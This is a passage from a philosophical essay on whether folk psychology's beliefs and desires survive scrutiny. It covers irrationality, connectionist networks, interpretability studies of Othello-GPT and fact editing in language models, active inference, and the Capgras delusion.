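The argument is weakest where it assumes that attributing beliefs and desires fails as soon as people are irrational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over two cents too little in change. The obvious explanation is that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a thief. An astronaut may set his controls wrongly because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. A man with a severe allergy to chocolate may eat a bar knowing exactly what will happen. These are all ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, though the person is not fully rational in any of them.

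Stich accepts that some irrationality is harder to understand. He contrasts two factory workers after an accident. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that entailed an equation any competent engineer would have taken as a warning, but the theorem needed to derive it was unknown until six months after the explosion. Oscar has a good excuse, because nobody expects an engineer to believe everything that follows from his data. Otto was supposed to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He says he saw the light, knew the instruction and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to give the order. Stich thinks we would look for a hidden motive, because we can't imagine making this mistake ourselves.

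That seems right about Oscar but too strong about Otto, since people with a shopping list in hand do walk past the shop where they meant to buy milk. Still, the contrast supports Stich's point that familiar mistakes cause folk psychology little trouble, however irrational they are. If he is right, folk psychology presumes that other people are like us rather than that they are rational, and Dennett's emphasis on rationality makes it look more fragile than it is.

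In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett considered allowing for mistakes by describing each subject with the set of steps that take her from one belief to another. A perfectly rational subject's set would contain every valid inference, while a real subject's contains fewer but can't be empty, or attributing beliefs to her would be pointless. Dennett doubted that anyone could justify drawing a line between these extremes, and compared it to a new rule of chess that makes a game with up to *k* illegal moves legal. But describing a mistake doesn't change the rules. A parent can use the illegal moves her son tends to make to predict his next one, without thinking that they are legal.

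Morton and Boyer go further and deny that folk psychology presumes rationality at all. Morton leaves rationality out of his core theory, and Boyer thinks people rely on many specific expectations, such as that someone who has seen a dog will believe there is a dog there. People also expect others to be irrational in some circumstances, and in many cultures they assume that an angry person will do things he later regrets.

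### What counts as normal

But if "normal" just means "what folk psychology explains", then folk psychology fails in unusual cases by definition, and its failure teaches us nothing about minds. The argument risks this circularity because people often decide that a mind is disordered when their usual explanations of its behaviour stop working. Boyer compares the experience to a computer's "syntax error" message, which indicates that something has gone wrong without explaining what.

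Boyer supports this with case histories that the ethnographer Georges Devereux collected among the Mohave. In one, a woman supposedly suffered from nymphomania, but an observer was struck that she sometimes didn't know what she was doing. In another, people noticed that a man having an epileptic fit felt no pain. Boyer finds only one case in which the reported behaviour, beating one's in-laws, could be seen as something other than a breach of psychological expectations. He admits that these cases illustrate his claim but don't prove it.

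The standard also changes as people find new explanations. In many places, people who talked aloud alone in the street used to seem disordered, but passers-by now assume they are on the phone. Psychiatrists have better evidence than passers-by, but usually somebody else has already noticed that a patient is behaving strangely. Boyer describes the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual as mostly a list of departures from what people expect of a mind. He doesn't raise the circularity objection, but his account strengthens it. If people become patients because folk psychology failed to make sense of them, hospital patients are a poor sample for measuring how often it fails.

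To avoid the circle, a defender of the argument needs another way of identifying unusual minds, such as neuropsychological tests. People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces, but many manage by attending to voices, ways of walking and details such as a nose or a beard. The only outward sign may be a short delay before they greet a friend. These people have unusual minds by the standard of the tests, yet the friend can predict most of what they do from their beliefs and desires, though he may mistake the delay for reluctance to talk. Aphasia, which disrupts speech, causes a more serious error. Listeners often take it for madness because they assume that disordered speech comes from disordered thought.

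These two conditions allow a fairer test. Folk psychology is wrong about some people whose minds we have independent reason to call unusual, but not about everything they do. Its accuracy depends largely on whether the disorder affects the reasoning and decisions that everyday explanation is about, or some other capacity, whose failure an onlooker may miss or misread.

Which cases count as unusual also depends on the presumption. The boy at the lemonade stand is irrational but much like the rest of us, while the future scientists may be more rational than we are and nothing like us. Dennett mentions a chess player who fails to predict a computer's moves because she is worse than it is at finding good ones, even though the computer is rational and in working order. Anyone who defends the normal-cases argument has to choose one of these standards and keep to it.

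### Models of a damaged mind

Computational models also rest on an assumption of normality. The design stance fails if a part breaks, and Dennett says that only the physical stance can predict the malfunction. So a model of how people normally reason is, by itself, another guide to normal cases.

The umbrella machine shows what such a model can add. Its action rule puts UMBRELLA in the intention box only if DRY is in the desire box. If damage removes this condition, the machine will take the umbrella whenever it believes it needs one to stay dry, even with NOT DRY in its desire box. An engineer who knows about the damage can easily predict this. A neighbour who has heard the woman say she wants to get soaked will expect her to leave the umbrella behind, and when she takes it, he will probably decide she didn't mean what she said.

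The engineer does better because she can remove or alter parts of her model one at a time. But she had to find out which part was damaged, and she couldn't learn this from the model of the intact machine. She also started with a complete model, which nobody has for human reasoning. The attendant in Dennett's asylum had no model of his patient's mind and did well with a pattern learned from experience. For many unusual people, relying on such patterns may still be the best anyone can do.

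Some models carry over unchanged from normal cases to unusual ones. In his reply to Egan, Stich points out that a scientist modelling Mrs T's vision would describe its states in the same way before and after her illness. Forgetting about McKinley doesn't affect what those states track. This is good support for premise 4 in the case of vision, but it doesn't help us decide what Mrs T believed about McKinley.

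Stich once hoped that a psychology based on syntax would do better with beliefs too. Egan replies that such a theory can't cover any generalisations that content-based theories miss, and that it would itself miss a large class of regularities in behaviour. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that the syntactic theory has the same faults Stich finds in content, including vagueness and dependence on the observer. These faults could arise because damage changes the patterns of cause and effect by which Stich's theory classifies states.

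### If the argument is sound

If a defender found a non-circular standard and good enough models, the levels view could accept the argument almost unchanged. Dennett thinks theorists should move from beliefs and desires to a system's design whenever they can, even if the system is perfectly rational, because only then can they explain the intelligence that talk of beliefs and desires takes for granted. When a subject is irrational, other theorists have to make the same move. On Dennett's version of the levels view, though, a model of Mrs T's memory wouldn't reveal what she really believed, because there may be no further fact about what she believed.

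The argument would give defenders of the replacement view less than they want, because anyone who makes it accepts that folk psychology is a good guide to normal cases. A theory can succeed over a limited range and still be badly wrong. Astronomers predicted eclipses for centuries while believing that the Sun went round the Earth. But Newton's mechanics also fails near the speed of light, and nobody concludes that mass does not exist. Churchland would need his other complaints about folk psychology to show that beliefs are less like mass than like the heavenly spheres of early astronomy, which turned out not to exist.

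A defender of the identity view can reply that the argument is about how people find out what others believe, not about what beliefs are. People can judge the temperature of bathwater by hand but not that of molten iron, and they misjudge even bathwater if they have just held snow. Temperature still depends on the motion of molecules. Similarly, Mrs T may have had an inner sentence that meant that McKinley was assassinated, whatever her visitors were inclined to say. The identity view also gives some reason to expect such cases. If a belief is a state of a mechanism, damage can leave it in place while destroying the beliefs that usually accompany it.

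Stich's analysis supports a more threatening argument. If "she believes it" means that she is like the speaker in whatever respects matter at the moment, Mrs T can count as a believer at the buttons and not in the interview, even though nothing in her has changed. No kind of computational state comes and goes with the topic of conversation, so psychologists would have no single kind of state to identify with the belief that McKinley was assassinated. The same would be true of healthy people, and unusual cases only make it easier to notice.

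The evidence for the analysis is fairly weak. It consists of what Stich, some colleagues and a few graduate students found natural to say about imaginary cases, and Stich now doubts that philosophers' reactions are a good guide to other people's. A defender of the identity view could reply that scientists often give a vague everyday word a fixed meaning, as chemists did with "salt". Even if the analysis is correct, the particular state that leads Mrs T to the red button could still be computational. The conversation would affect only whether people call it a belief about McKinley.

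## Whether each belief must be a separate part of the mechanism

Anyone who says that Mrs T kept one belief about McKinley and lost the others treats beliefs as things that can be gained or lost separately. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that folk psychology is committed to this view. They also built a small neural network that stores facts without a separate part for each one. They conclude that if human memory works like that network, there are no beliefs. This is the first point on which the identity, replacement and levels views disagree about something researchers can check by looking inside a mechanism.

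### Forgetting one thing and acting on another

Ramsey and colleagues use "propositional modularity" for the view that beliefs and desires have content, cause behaviour and other attitudes, and are functionally discrete. That is, a person can gain, lose or act on one of them while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. But Egan notes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that, strictly speaking, people gain and lose beliefs in small clusters. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him.

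Discreteness matters most when someone has two reasons for the same act. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office, and to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks will be there. She goes to the office. According to folk psychology, either desire could have caused her to go, or both could have, and there is a fact about which it was. Her desire to send e-mail may have played no part this time, although it would have been enough if she hadn't wanted to see the assistant.

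Inference works the same way. Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. He knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. When he infers that the butler is lying, he may be relying on what he knows about the hotel, the train, or both.

Before neural networks became popular, nearly all psychological models of memory were modular in this way. In a semantic network, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can erase one node and leave the others unchanged, and can identify which nodes were active when the model answered a question. The umbrella machine is modular too, since an engineer could delete RAIN from its belief box without affecting CLOUD.

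### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that classifies simple sentences about animals as true or false. Each sentence is encoded as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. For example, "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. The network has one input unit for each of the sixteen digits, four "hidden" units between input and output, and one output unit. The training set had ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills" and "Fish have fleas". Backpropagation, a standard learning algorithm, adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

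The network's 73 adjustable numbers are 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights out of them, and five "biases", which are constants that the hidden and output units add to their totals. None of these numbers is reserved for a single proposition.

A simpler network with no hidden units couldn't separate the true sentences from the false ones. It would in effect add a score for the animal to a score for the feature. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have fins" are true, while "Dogs have fins" and "Fish have legs" are false. Both pairs use the same animals and features, so they would have the same combined score, and no cut-off could put both true sentences above it and both false ones below. The hidden units have to combine the two halves of a sentence, and the same four units do this for all sixteen sentences.

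The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training set.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, but with "Fish have eggs" added to the list. Adding a fact to a semantic network adds a node, but Network B differs from Network A in many places, and none of the differences can be singled out as the belief that fish have eggs. They argue that it also makes no sense to ask whether Network A used "Dogs have fur" when it judged "Cats have fur", because many of the same weights help with both. At Fodor's suggestion, they add that folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in some psychologically important way, but the indefinitely many networks that store that information have nothing in common that a network modeller could describe.

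The comparison between A and B is weaker than it looks. Modellers usually start training from random weights, so two runs on the same sixteen propositions would probably also end with different weights. A fairer test would be to teach Network A the new fact and see how much else changed. The difficulty of saying which fact was at work is the better part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on this comparison.

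Ramsey and colleagues argue that if a certain kind of model gives the best account of human memory, then beliefs don't exist, any more than caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought was heat. These models spread their information across many weights, their hidden units don't individually stand for anything, and their builders offer them as theories of the mind and not just of its wiring. Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that the models are right. They expect critics like Fodor to accept the conditional but argue that, since people obviously have beliefs, the models must be wrong.

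Ramsey and colleagues accept that people can be badly wrong about things that exist. But they say caloric had to be abandoned because nothing in the new theory of heat was enough like it, and they think nothing in Network A is enough like a belief. They admit that this is a judgement call.

### Separate in function but not in place

Some early critics, including Dennett, doubted that such networks would scale up from fifteen or twenty propositions to thousands. Language models have since shown that they can. Another objection was that Henry remembers where the keys are as soon as someone tells him, whereas Network A would need retraining. A language model can also use a new fact without retraining if the fact is in the prompt. Ramsey and colleagues replied more simply that if the models fail, their own conditional is true by default, because its antecedent is false. That is logically correct,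 but a conditional that is true only for that reason gives no grounds for doubting that people have beliefs.

Egan objects to an inference Ramsey and colleagues make. They reason that because no identifiable part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition has no effects. This follows only if a representation must be a separate part to have effects, which they never show. Radio illustrates the possibility they would have to rule out. Signals from two stations produce a single fluctuating voltage in an aerial, and neither has its own stretch of wire. A tuner can still select either signal, so that only that station comes out of the loudspeaker.

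Egan also argues that beliefs could be causes even if nothing in network theory corresponded to a belief. She compares them with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which she says causes the disease even though the complex structure that makes it up may be of no special interest to biochemists. The example is a poor one, because biologists traced the disease long ago to the change of a single letter in a gene for haemoglobin, which gives the sickle cell gene a clear biochemical counterpart. But her general point doesn't depend on this example. A rise in interest rates can lower house prices even though physicists couldn't say what all interest rate rises have in common.

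She also describes a very simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which a modeller can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network. This example shows that representations can be functionally discrete even when their storage is distributed, but it doesn't show that brains or large networks work this way.

Ramsey and colleagues had anticipated this possibility. A word processor may store a sentence across many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. They conceded that finding a similar hidden code in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

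The critics' most specific suggestion was that a belief is the pattern of activation that appears when the network receives the proposition. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. But an activation pattern lasts only as long as its input, while a person can go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The lasting belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions can't be active in one inference and idle in another, as Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train can.

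Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that in a neural network, active judgements would be in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. This accounts for the kangaroo example but doesn't settle the Clouseau one. To settle that, someone would have to show that a stored fact sometimes contributes to a network's activity and sometimes doesn't.

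Martin Davies, whom Egan discusses, places a different demand on the mechanism. Someone who infers that Oscar and Elmer are unmarried because each is a bachelor uses one concept twice. Davies thinks this commits common sense to a single inner state that produces both inferences. Many networks have no such state. Their patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar, for example, resemble each other but have no exact part in common. Egan replies that people who credit someone with the concept *bachelor* claim only that one ability lies behind both inferences, not how that ability works.

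Bogdan poses the same issue as a dilemma. If propositional modularity requires only that *some* mechanism make belief talk true, hardly any network could conflict with it. If it requires the mechanism itself to have separate parts with an inner grammar, a network could conflict with it, but ordinary people are no longer committed to it. He adds that introspection doesn't help, because his own spontaneous thinking seems to consist of loose, half-formed associations, which would strongly favor neural networks.

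This seems right about grammar but not about Alice. Ordinary people ask whether she went to the office because she wanted to see the assistant, and they expect the question to have an answer. If nothing in her could make one answer better than another, people would have been wrong about something that matters to them, although they might reasonably stop assuming that there is an answer and still hold that people have beliefs.

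### A board that nobody described

Ramsey and colleagues could only guess what larger networks would contain, but researchers have since been able to look inside them. In the best-known case, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello.

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. A square can therefore turn from black to white several times without anyone playing there again. Li and colleagues gave the model only lists of moves, with no picture of the board and no rules. Each move was one of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can put a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal play, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29%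 before training. Memory of whole games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game with one particular opening out of the four possible from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02% on a test set that included such games.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input and predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, never had an error rate below 20%. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The same probes on an untrained copy of the model stayed above 25%, so training had added something to the model that the probes could detect.

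To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, say from white to black, and then let the model finish its prediction. In 1,000 positions from legal play, they compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

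This is close to what Ramsey and colleagues asked their critics to find. The information is spread over 512 activations per layer, yet an experimenter can change one item and leave the rest of the board as it was. The altered item also behaves as a false belief should. The moves played so far imply that the square is white, but the model represents it as black and makes its predictions accordingly. The alteration wasn't quite like erasing a sentence, though, because later layers partly restored the original colour and the researchers had to repeat the change layer by layer.

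They also asked something like the question about Clouseau by changing squares one at a time and measuring how much each contributed to a given prediction. In the model trained on random legal play, the squares that made the move legal mattered a lot, and the others almost always mattered less. In a model trained on championship games, many more squares mattered, as one would expect if it was also learning strategy. So the model has separate states, some of which contribute to an output while others contribute little or nothing.

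But this method can't always identify the cause. Suppose a move is legal because it traps discs in two directions. Changing a square on either line alone leaves the move legal, so it could look as if neither square has any effect. Likewise, Alice would still go to the office if she lost either one of her desires. A researcher would have to trace the activity that actually led to the act to find out which desire caused it.

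### Later work on Othello-GPT

A probe with hidden units is a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) spells out the worry that the probe, not the model, worked out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) had already largely answered this worry. Linear probes do badly when the labels are "black" and "white", but well when they are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. The researchers could also steer the model's moves by adding simple vectors to its activations. So the model did hold the information in a simple form, but the original probes used the colour labels that people use.

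That should worry anyone who hopes to find beliefs by searching for the contents people would naturally attribute, because an onlooker would have said that the model represents a square as black.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and compared their inner states using a technique from translation research. It presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board. If that is right, it counts against the claim that networks with different weights have nothing in common beyond the information they store, since their states may be arranged in the same way even if no individual number matches.

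*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure within the representation of the board. Using a separate probe for each square treats "C4 is mine" and "D6 is mine" as unrelated facts, although both combine a square with a colour, and the same squares and colours recur in other combinations. Fodor would welcome evidence of this kind of systematicity, though maps are also systematic in this way.

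### What a probe can show

A probe's score means little until one knows how well somebody could do without looking inside the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring scores from a floor, which is what a simple description of the input already predicts, to a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The result is the fraction

*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

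For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor comes from a program that records who placed each disc but ignores the flips, which is right about 80% of squares. The linear black-and-white probe managed only 74%, so *U* = (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.3, and its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks anything beyond who placed each disc. A nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the gap with Garg's decoders. The 2023 linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% and recovered 92%. On this measure it is better evidence of an inner board than the original linear probes were, and it doesn't depend on a complicated probe.

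Garg applied the same test to probes for truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent true and false statements differently, along a single direction in their activations. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier that uses only the wording gets 97–99% right, so a good probe score on those statements is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. But when Garg trained the wording classifier on number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to chance (49%), while the published probes reached 97%. This means something in the activations distinguishes true from false statements across quite different subjects.

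Whether that something is a belief depends partly on how the model uses it. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle in philosophers' theories of content. Information principles say that a state represents what it is correlated with. Use principles say that it represents whatever it leads the system to deal with in later processing and behaviour. Probes measure information. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, which a botanist can read with some accuracy, but the tree doesn't use that information. Similarly, a probe may find information that plays no part in the model's answers, and Garg's method doesn't test for use either.

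The experiments that altered Othello-GPT's board show that it passes both tests. Chalmers thinks they also make a stronger case that the model has an attitude whose content is the state of the board, though he prefers to talk of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the representation helps predict moves, but denies that calling it a "world model" is enough to show that the model understands the game. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust inner representations. They leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require, which is mostly a question about behaviour.

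Probes also have practical limits. A researcher can train one only if she already knows which statements are true, which is easy for a board game but hard for most of what people argue about. She also has to decide in advance what to look for. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues in 2024 that partly avoids this. Their probes detect names and countries, then match each name to the country the model has tied it to, giving propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This lets them read out combinations for which nobody trained a separate probe.

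### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Othello-GPT's representation of the board lasts only as long as the game, whereas Henry's belief about the keys is a standing one, like most of the beliefs people attribute to each other. Changing a fact in a language model's weights is a closer test of standing beliefs.

Chalmers describes the best-known attempt, by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. They gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". Then they scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and put the original activations back one place at a time to see which restored the answer. Activations just before the output mattered most, as one would expect, followed by those in a particular middle layer. Researchers can then adjust that layer so that the model answers "Rome". This looks like a change of belief,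 because the edited model also advises people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome.

But if the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't complete it with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would normally be able to answer in both directions, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief, more like a habit of going from the tower to a city. Chalmers mentions a similar problem with words and concepts, since such methods show that a model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

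People's memories also work better in one direction than another. Many can say at once which letter follows Q but have to stop and think which comes before it. So one failure on a reversed prompt isn't enough to show that the model has no belief about the tower, but it does show that the researchers hadn't found a single state with all the effects that belief would have according to folk psychology. The fact may be stored in several places, or the model may have had separate dispositions that looked like one belief because they happened to agree.

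The result is evidence both for and against the view of Ramsey and colleagues. Experimenters changed a large distributed network's answers about one tower by adjusting one layer, and many related answers changed accordingly, which would have been surprising if stored facts were inseparable. But what they changed doesn't match the belief as people would describe it.

### Predictions where there should be desires

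Researchers have learned more about belief than about desire from probing and editing. Chalmers notes that neither method obviously extends to goals, and a model that represents an earthquake might be predicting one or aiming to cause one. In one family of theories about the brain, the difference between belief and desire seems to disappear.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. On this account, the woman with the umbrella has a model that predicts she will be dry, and she acts to bring this about. She has no separate desire to stay dry in addition to her beliefs about the weather. If the theory is right and leaves out desires, the belief-desire principle may be wrong to include them.

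Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that there is no real conflict. They distinguish active inference models of movement from active inference models of decisions. When the woman's arm reaches out, her motor system may work by predicting the sensations of reaching, but we need not call that prediction a desire. Models of decisions also contain a separate probability distribution over outcomes, usually called the agent's "prior preferences", which is mathematically a prediction but functions as a desire.

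The umbrella case shows how. Suppose the preference distribution gives "dry" a probability of 0.9 and "wet" 0.1, and the woman's credence in rain is 0.3. Leaving aside what she might learn from each option, the model scores an option by the average logarithm of the preferred probabilities of its outcomes:

- With the umbrella: ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11.
- Without it: 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.76.

The umbrella has the higher score, so she takes it. If she wanted to get wet, the 0.9 and the 0.1 would swap and she would leave it behind, with the same credence in rain. All these numbers are probabilities, but the 0.3 should change when the sky clears and the 0.9 should not. People distinguish her beliefs from her desires in roughly this way. The argument also fits Mellor's view that causal role separates the attitudes.

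Smith and his co-authors simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and argued that the models can separate a drive to gain information from a drive for reward more precisely than everyday talk does. The dark room comes from an old objection that a creature that only wanted its predictions to come true could find a dark room, predict darkness, and stay there. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Colin Klein argued that this problem is serious, and that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or would take too much computation. Adding a preference for food or company gets the agent out of the room, but a critic can fairly say that this reintroduces desire under another name.

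That would be good news for folk psychology. The criticism is a problem for the claim that prediction *explains* motivation, but not for the claim that these models contain something like desires. Folk psychology would face a more serious problem if preferences in real brains were inseparable from beliefs, so that evidence about what was going to happen always changed what a person wanted. That seems unlikely, since people can be quite sure it will rain and still want to stay dry, but the mathematics of the model doesn't settle whether it is true of brains.

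### Findings that would favour each view

The strongest support for the identity view would be a way to change one standing belief in a person or a network, with all the consequences that folk psychology expects and few others. For example, a model edited to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would mention the tower when asked about Rome, in French as well as English, and would still place the Colosseum in Rome. Researchers would also need to trace the activity in a case like Clouseau's and identify which belief he had used. Even this evidence would support separate inner states more than inner sentences, which would also require evidence of grammar.

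The replacement view is right only if human memory is like Network A as Ramsey and colleagues described it. Changing one fact would then keep disturbing unrelated ones in ways that their content couldn't explain, and as the tools for studying memory improved, it would make less sense to ask which stored fact had played a causal role. Othello-GPT is some evidence that large networks needn't be like this. It is weak evidence about people, since nobody has examined a human memory in the same way, and a game board is much tidier than people's knowledge of hotels and trains.

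Suppose instead that two people answer every question about the Eiffel Tower alike, but one stores its location once and the other stores it separately for each direction and each language. If attributing the same belief to both kept predicting their behavior, the levels view would explain this most simply. A defender of the identity view could say that the two people have different computational states that happen to deserve the same name, but would then have to explain why the name is useful.

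Defenders of the levels view might disagree about Alice's case. Suppose she has both desires at full strength, but a neuroscientist can show that only her wish to see her assistant influenced her that morning. Egan can easily accept this because she takes desires to be inner causes. It is harder for Dennett to accept, because the intentional stance would have predicted the trip from either desire. Unless Alice did something telling when she arrived, such as ignoring her computer, her behaviour alone wouldn't show that one of the desires had no influence.

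## Delusions as a test

Researchers have partly traced how people came to hold a few delusions, though nobody can yet trace a real person's desires in the way the imaginary case of Alice requires. They have paid most attention to the Capgras delusion, in which a person is convinced that a double has replaced someone close to him, often his wife or a parent. This rare delusion can accompany schizophrenia or dementia or follow a head injury, and the person may otherwise be lucid.

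### What the neighbour can explain

Ellis and Lewis (2001) describe a British teacher who, after a car crash, came to believe that his wife had died in it and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He felt uncomfortable with her, and he successfully sued the other driver for the distress. Anyone who knew what he believed could explain this with the belief-desire principle, since a man who thinks an unwanted stranger has moved into his house will avoid her if he can. Some patients with this delusion have been prepared to kill the "impostor", so other people have good reason to find out what they believe.

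Patients also reason about the impostor in the ordinary way. *Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who took his parents for impostors after a traffic accident left him in a coma for three weeks. When the researchers asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS agreed that it was surprising and said that perhaps his father had paid the man to take care of him. His father also used folk psychology to try to change DS's mind. He walked into DS's room, announced that he had sent the impostor away to China, and introduced himself as the real father. This worked for a while, but within about a week DS was saying that the impostor had returned.

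So if we take the belief as given, folk psychology does fairly well, even in these unusual cases. It does much worse at explaining why a lucid man has this belief, or why he keeps it when everyone he trusts tells him it's false. It is hard to see why resentment of his parents, or another hidden motive a neighbour might suspect, would make DS take them for impostors when he saw them but never when he spoke to them on the telephone.

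### A familiar face that has no effect

The telephone calls suggest that something had gone wrong with DS's response to faces. Researchers already knew that some people with prosopagnosia still react to familiar faces that they can't recognise. Their skin conducts electricity slightly better when they see a face they used to know, because arousal raises the level of sweat in the skin's ducts. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that the Capgras delusion is the reverse of this condition, in that the patient recognises his wife's face but has lost the bodily response that normally goes with it. They predicted that Capgras patients would show no extra skin response to familiar faces.

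Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, measured skin responses to faces in five patients with the delusion, five other psychiatric patients on similar medication, and five healthy middle-aged people. Both comparison groups responded more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. The Capgras patients responded normally to tones, so their skin responses were not impaired in general.

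Hirstein and Ramachandran got a similar result with DS, whom they tested three times over six weeks, with six students for comparison. Five of the six students responded significantly more to familiar faces. DS's average responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces, in microsiemens, were 0.12 and 0.03 in the first session, 0.64 and 0.55 in the second, and 0.46 and 0.72 in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant. But in the first session his average response was four times as large for familiar faces, and with only seven familiar faces and eight unfamiliar ones, a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance. The third session, in which his average response was larger for unfamiliar faces, is better evidence that he had lost the normal pattern.

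Some patients have delusions about voices. *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices* (Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues) reports a patient whose skin responded to familiar faces but not to familiar voices. *Auditory Delusional Misidentification* (Shaw, Durrant and colleagues, 2024) describes Mrs W, a 70-year-old woman in hospital during the Covid pandemic, when patients could speak to relatives only from a distance. She was sure that the man on the telephone was not her husband, because his tone and words were different, yet she recognised her husband's photograph at once. DS had the opposite pattern. These are single cases, like most reports of the delusion, but they fit the idea that the delusion arises through whichever sense has lost its emotional effect.

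### Why a second impairment seems necessary

The lost response helps to explain why the patient thinks of an impostor, but it doesn't seem to be enough for a delusion. In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995) tested four patients with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. These patients recognised familiar faces normally but, like the Capgras patients, had no greater skin response to them than to unfamiliar ones. Tranel later confirmed that they still correctly identified their spouses and other relatives.

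Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2009), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, find the same mismatch in six other kinds of delusion or proposed route to one. For example, people with the Cotard delusion believe that they are dead. One suggestion is that their bodies have stopped responding emotionally to anything, which is what one would expect of a dead person. But there is a disease, pure autonomic failure, that abolishes these responses, and people who have it don't conclude that they have died. Coltheart and colleagues therefore defend a two-factor theory. For the Capgras delusion, it goes like this:

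1. Brain damage disconnects the system that recognises faces from the system that produces bodily arousal, though each still works.
2. The man sees his wife and recognises her face. Some unconscious process expects the usual response, which doesn't come.
3. Unconscious reasoning looks for a hypothesis that would explain this, and settles on the hypothesis that she is a stranger who looks like his wife.
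4. He has the conscious thought "This isn't my wife."
5. His wife, friends and doctors give him evidence that she is. If the disconnection is his only impairment, he changes his mind. If he also has an impairment in the system that evaluates beliefs, he doesn't.

The first factor, here the disconnection, varies from one delusion to another. The second, faulty evaluation of beliefs, is supposed to be the same in all of them. Coltheart and colleagues tentatively place this second factor towards the side of the right frontal lobe, an area that was intact in Tranel's four patients. Hirstein and Ramachandran had also suspected a second lesion on the right, because they wondered why DS didn't just think "I know that is my father but I no longer feel the warmth".

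Everything before step 4 is unconscious. This matters for folk psychology because the teacher could not have told anyone why he thought his wife was an impostor. People don't notice their skin responses, so he didn't notice that his was missing and then reason about it. If he gave reasons, such as small differences in her appearance, he would have made them up afterwards.

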